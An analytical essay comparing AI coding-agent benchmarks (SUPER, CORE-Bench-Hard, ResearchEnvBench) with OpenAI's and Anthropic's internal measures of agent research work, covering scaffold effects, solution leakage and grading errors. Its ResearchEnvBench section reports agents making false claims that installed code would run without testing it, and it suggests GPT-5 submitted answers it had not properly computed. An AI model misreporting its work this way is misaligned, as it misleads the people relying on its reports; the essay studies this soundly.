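Changing the scaffold even reverses the order of the models. In Smolagents Coder, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, came first of eight and GPT-5 came last, though most of the differences there are within the noise. In Asta Code, the only one of the three scaffolds designed for SUPER, GPT-5 scored 13.5%, slightly below the 14.4% that GPT-4o got with the original ReAct-SUPER in 2024. A researcher who tested GPT-5 only in Asta Code might have concluded that models hadn't improved at this skill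 in a year. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model can't do the work or the scaffold hinders it.

Bragg and colleagues guess that OpenAI tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, which had become common, and that this made the model less adaptable to other setups. They add that if they are right and the trend continues, scaffolds built for a particular application may lose much of their value. Their guess about the tuning fits the SUPER scores, and the tool-call format is an obvious candidate for what OpenAI trained the model on.

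But in their own results, GPT-5 did much better in Smolagents Coder than in ReAct on E2E-Bench, where the agent carries out a small research project from a detailed description. It scored 62.8 ± 9.8% in Smolagents Coder and 30.0 ± 11.9% in ReAct. On the harder version, ReAct led 42.1% to 30.3%, a difference within the margin of error. On the short data-science questions of DS-1000, the two scaffolds were nearly level, at 75.7% and 78.0%. So GPT-5 could clearly work in Smolagents Coder, and its trouble on SUPER has more to do with the kind of task, where the agent has to install and repair someone else's code.

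In Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 probably stopped early on many tasks, either giving up or submitting an answer it hadn't properly computed. It spent $0.08 per task, about a seventh of what it spent in ReAct, and it's hard to read a repository, work through a series of installation errors and edit the data loader for so little. GPT-5 mini doesn't fit this explanation as well, because its average cost more than doubled in Smolagents Coder while its score fell by more than half, although a few expensive attempts could account for the extra cost.

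Memory may explain Asta Code's result. The 2024 agents could see only the last 500 characters of each earlier output. AstaBench's ReAct cuts each output to 16,384 bytes but then keeps it, so an agent can still consult a readme file it opened ten steps earlier. If Asta Code inherited the old trimming along with the rest of the 2024 design, GPT-5 would have had to work from its own notes. Reasoning effort could also be an explanation, because it varied among the task-specific agents.

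### Why the 2024 and 2025 scores don't belong on one line

GPT-4o scored lower on SUPER's 45 complete tasks in 2025 than in 2024. With ReAct, its score fell from 12.2% to 5.9%. With the edit command, it fell from 14.4% in ReAct-SUPER to 5.6% in the rebuilt version, Asta Code. Either drop could be chance, since with 45 tasks the margin of error on each is about 12 points if the results are treated as independent. But the tasks were the same in both years and both scores fell by more than half, so the 2025 set-up may have been harder for this model.

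That may be because Bogin's team wrote its instructions for research tasks and included worked examples, while AstaBench's ReAct is meant to show what a model can do without such help. The two teams' different test environments may also have contributed.

The jump from 16.3% to 41.1% therefore mixes a change of model with a change of set-up. If the newer set-up is the harder one, the comparison understates how much the models improved. GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same 2025 scaffold are 35.2 points apart, with a margin of 14.5. (The figure 16.3% also appears twice in the 2025 table, for o3 in ReAct and GPT-4.1 in Asta Code. This is a coincidence.)

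### Ageing tasks and public solutions

The tasks may also have changed between the two tests. An agent working on SUPER downloads packages, datasets and models from other people's servers. If someone deletes a dataset from Google Drive, a task that needs it becomes impossible, and the best achievable score drops by 2.2 points. New package releases cause less obvious problems, because each year the default versions differ more from the ones the repository's authors used. An agent in 2025 could run into conflicts that the experts didn't see in 2024.

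The main safeguard is that anyone can rerun the expert solutions with the recorded versions of the repository and packages. If an expert's notebook no longer runs in the current test environment, something in the task or the environment has broken, and an agent's failure on that task is not evidence about the agent's ability. Running all 45 notebooks in AstaBench's environment would help show how much of GPT-4o's drop came from decay.

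The records don't help, though, if a dataset has been deleted or if the test machine has a newer version of Python that the old packages don't support. They also don't make the work easier for the agent, which has to find a working combination of packages by itself. According to Bragg and colleagues, AstaBench's October 2025 update adjusted the instructions for the paper-search tasks, but not those for SUPER.

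Leaked solutions, by contrast, would raise scores. The expert notebooks are public, so a developer may have included them in a model's training data, deliberately or not. The model could have learned the gold answers from them, or just details such as which package version to install. Bragg and colleagues also released their experiment logs, which include the agents' successful attempts. And since the tasks require internet access, an agent could in principle look up a solution during the test.

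The 2025 scores are some evidence that GPT-5's result did not come from leakage. A model that had memorized the answers could submit them from any scaffold, but GPT-5 scored 3.6% in one and 13.5% in another. Remembered package versions should also have helped it in all three scaffolds. This argument doesn't apply to later models, whose developers have had more time to collect the notebooks and logs.

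AstaBench limits the search tools for its literature benchmarks to papers from before a set date, but SUPER's tasks have no such cutoff. In the launch post, Bragg and colleagues announced plans for new problems based on scientific work newer than the models' training data. For SUPER, that would mean new repositories and expert solutions. Solutions for 45 new tasks would cost about $5,900 at the 2024 price.

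## What other tests and AI laboratories' own figures show

AstaBench includes a second test of running researchers' code, CORE-Bench-Hard, whose creators declared it solved in December 2025. Scores on it have risen much further than the published scores on SUPER.

### Reproducing papers whose code is known to run

CORE-Bench-Hard uses papers from computer science, social science and medicine. Each paper comes with a capsule of code and data that the benchmark's creators had already run successfully. The agent installs the packages the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the results, some of which it has to read off figures. The creators ran every task three times and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. They kept only code that finished in under 45 minutes.

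In CORE-Bench-Hard, the agent runs the code as published. It doesn't have to substitute a dataset or find the line that limits an experiment to ten examples, as it might in SUPER. SUPER's 2024 agents did worst at this kind of work. On AstaBench's 37 CORE-Bench-Hard tasks, Bragg and colleagues got 56.8% with OpenAI's o3, compared with 16.3% on SUPER, so CORE-Bench-Hard was clearly easier for that model. GPT-5 scored 45.9%, close to its best SUPER score of 41.1%. The two models' scores on CORE-Bench-Hard differ by four tasks, which could be chance.

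The highest score came from changing the scaffold, as Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) describes. Kapoor is on the Princeton team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a site that compares agents on several benchmarks. The team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and got 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and got 78%, which the team checked and confirmed.

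| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

With 45 tasks and one run per score, only the gap for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be due to chance. The team's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also shows that running the full set with that model cost less in Claude Code ($87) than in the two runs that scored 42% ($153 and $169).

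Kapoor's two possible explanations are that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, and that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The team built CORE-Agent with smolagents, the library also used for the scaffold in which GPT-5 scored 3.6% on SUPER. Two strong models from different companies therefore did badly in smolagents-based scaffolds and far better elsewhere, which makes it more likely that GPT-5's low SUPER scores are due to the scaffolds.

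Carlini also pointed out faults in the benchmark's grading. The team checked the answers by hand and concluded that nine tasks had errors. Some experiments give exactly the same number every time, so the range of acceptable answers had no width and a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected reasonable interpretations. One was impossible because a dataset's web address no longer worked. The team dropped that task and accepted Opus 4.5's answers on the other eight, which raised its score to 95%, or 42 of 44. (The automatic grader had passed 35 answers, so only seven can have changed from wrong to right. Presumably the agent had already passed one of the eight.)

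Kapoor points out that such errors were much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%. They matter for strong agents because they limit the highest possible score. SUPER's fixed tolerance of 0.01 prevents the rounding problem, but ambiguous instructions and dead links could still affect it. If SUPER had the same proportion of faulty tasks, a perfect agent might score only about 80%.

Opus 4.5's result is good evidence that by late 2025 an agent could install and run most working published code. It is weaker evidence about SUPER's tasks, which require adapting the code, because the agent didn't have to do that here. Kapoor adds that real reproduction attempts may be harder, since the benchmark excludes long runs and asks for only some of each paper's results. In the two remaining failures, the agent couldn't resolve package conflicts and didn't identify the right results.

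### Building the software environment

Agents did much worse on *ResearchEnvBench*, a test of set-up alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 44 machine-learning repositories created since January 2024, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. They looked for code that needs GPUs, trains models on several GPUs at once, or includes parts that the user has to compile.

The agent starts on a machine with two GPUs and their drivers but no machine-learning packages. It has to install whatever the repository needs, and may add files but not change the repository's own code. When it declares itself finished or runs out of time, the researchers freeze the machine and run hidden tests. The tests check whether the main training or inference script starts on a CPU, whether the installed packages can detect the GPU, and whether the code runs on one GPU and on several. The researchers ignore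 tests that don't apply to a repository. The agent also has to report what works, and the researchers compare its report with the test results.

| Test | Repositories | Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | Claude Code with GLM-4.7 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | NexAU with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a CPU | 29 | 58.6% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Detects the GPU | 44 | 79.5% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
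| Runs on one GPU | 43 | 44.2% | 48.8% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| Runs on several GPUs | 32 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| False claims in the agent's report | 44 | 4 | 18 | 20 | 16 |

The agents' scores are too close to rank them. On the CPU test, the best and worst agents differ by two repositories. The large drop in scores is between detecting a GPU and running the repository's code on it.

Wang and colleagues sorted the missing-module errors from failed runs into three main groups. In the first, the missing module is a compiled extension, which has to match the exact versions of the machine-learning framework and GPU software. In the second, it is an ordinary helper package, such as a tool for logging experiments, which a person would install quickly. In the third, the repository uses two machine-learning frameworks and the agent installs only one.

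Codex and NexAU both failed on Meta's Sapiens repository because their environments lacked compiled operations that its training script calls. These operations belong to a package called mmcv, which can appear to be installed without them. Codex spent 12.4 minutes on the repository and NexAU 10.3, and each built an environment of more than 11 gigabytes.

Most of the false claims arose because agents saw an installation finish without errors and reported that the code would run, without trying it. Codex made far fewer such claims, mainly because it left fields blank when it was unsure, but its code ran no more often than the other agents' code.

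### How hard are dependencies?

Wang and colleagues attribute most failures in ResearchEnvBench to incomplete dependency resolution and fragile version requirements, whereas dependencies were among the easier categories in SUPER. Much of this difference comes from what else each benchmark tests, because the success rates were similar. SUPER's agent solved 54% of 30 dependency problems, and the ResearchEnvBench agents got 52% to 59% of 29 repositories to run on a CPU. Dependencies looked easy in SUPER because the agent did even worse at configuration and data. ResearchEnvBench has no such categories, so almost any failure in it is a set-up failure.

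It is still odd that agents from late 2025 did no better than one from 2024. GPU requirements don't seem to fully explain this, because more than 40% of attempts at the CPU test failed too. Success on one GPU was only 6 to 14 points lower than on a CPU, though the two tests cover different sets of repositories. GPU requirements could still be an indirect cause. In Sapiens, the missing GPU extension also stopped the code from running on a CPU. An agent working on SUPER could have tried to remove the call to the extension, but ResearchEnvBench forbids changes to the code.

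Wang and colleagues describe SUPER's evaluation as "CPU execution", but SUPER also requires the correct numerical result. Their own CPU test only requires the script to run in a minimal configuration, so stricter checking doesn't explain the CPU results. The multi-GPU test, however, requires more than anything in SUPER.

A more likely explanation is that the repositories are harder. Wang and colleagues chose them for their complexity, whereas a typical dependency problem in SUPER requires installing an older version of one package. SUPER's masked problems also start after a human expert has completed the earlier steps. An agent starting from an empty machine has to install every package correctly, and one missing extension fails the whole repository.

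Feedback probably matters as well. A SUPER agent can't report a result until it has run the experiment, so it sees the error messages that identify missing packages. In ResearchEnvBench an agent can stop after installation without running the code. The average attempt took between 7 and 13 minutes, which suggests many agents stopped while they could still have found problems.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was tested on both CORE-Bench-Hard and ResearchEnvBench, which makes its results the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It scored 62% on CORE-Bench-Hard before any correction of grading errors, and there it also had to find the right answers. On ResearchEnvBench, it got 52% of repositories running on a CPU and 42% on one GPU. These lower scores are consistent with ResearchEnvBench's repositories being harder, though the gap between 62% and 52% is well within the margin of error. Running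 the same agents on SUPER's dependency problems would be a better test.

### What OpenAI measured in daily use

Benchmark tasks have to be easy to grade, but the work researchers give to agents often isn't. OpenAI estimated agents' success at this kind of work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released in November. Without human intervention, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

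OpenAI had explained its approach in an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The company took tasks that its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two posts don't form a single series.

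Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier can't judge a fifth of the tasks and finds that 46% of the rest succeeded. The success rate for all tasks could then be from 37%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

The November figures also apply only when nobody intervenes. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who is willing to help an agent will therefore get more finished work than the November figures suggest.

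SUPER's tasks are close in length to the boundary between OpenAI's two groups, since the experts' pay implies about 3.3 to 4.4 hours of work per solution. The results are hard to compare, though GPT-5's 41.1% on SUPER falls between OpenAI's rates of 46% and 35%. GPT-5 is more than a year older than the agents OpenAI used in October 2026, and the work is different. SUPER's experts started with an unfamiliar repository that was often no longer maintained, while OpenAI's researchers work on code that their colleagues use every day and can explain. Someone who already knew the code might finish a SUPER-like task much faster, in which case OpenAI would put it in a shorter time group.

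The most relevant evidence in OpenAI's September post is less precise. Staff reported that agents were especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. This suggests that agents had become useful for getting experiments to run, at least on code in active use.

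OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate. They may learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those, or they may give agents harder work as the agents improve. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better delegation could account for some of the improvement. In an invented example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks while monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the mix, the average would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The September post reported a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for changes in what researchers delegate.

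OpenAI evaluates its own agents, and outsiders can't inspect its tasks or check the classifier's decisions, whereas anyone can rerun SUPER's expert solutions. The company published unflattering figures, including the 25%, and The Rundown AI reports that researchers it interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. That makes it less likely that OpenAI deliberately flattered its agents, but a classifier can still mistake a plausible result for a correct one.

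*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. One extrapolation from benchmark results implies that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability by September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times the length found in OpenAI's data, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to automatic grading, which favors clear-cut tasks. SUPER's tasks are of this kind because their instructions are fully specified.

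However, the 80% threshold makes the contrast look larger. Some real requests are impossible, and if these make up more than a fifth of the tasks at a given length, no agent can reach 80% at that length. SUPER, by contrast, contains only tasks that an expert had solved. The comparison is also between an extrapolation and observed use, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

Anthropic's measure covers all of its AI research and development, including work that staff don't delegate, so it avoids the delegation problem. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, which is a looser standard than finishing it unaided. Some of the ratings used for the estimate come from Claude.
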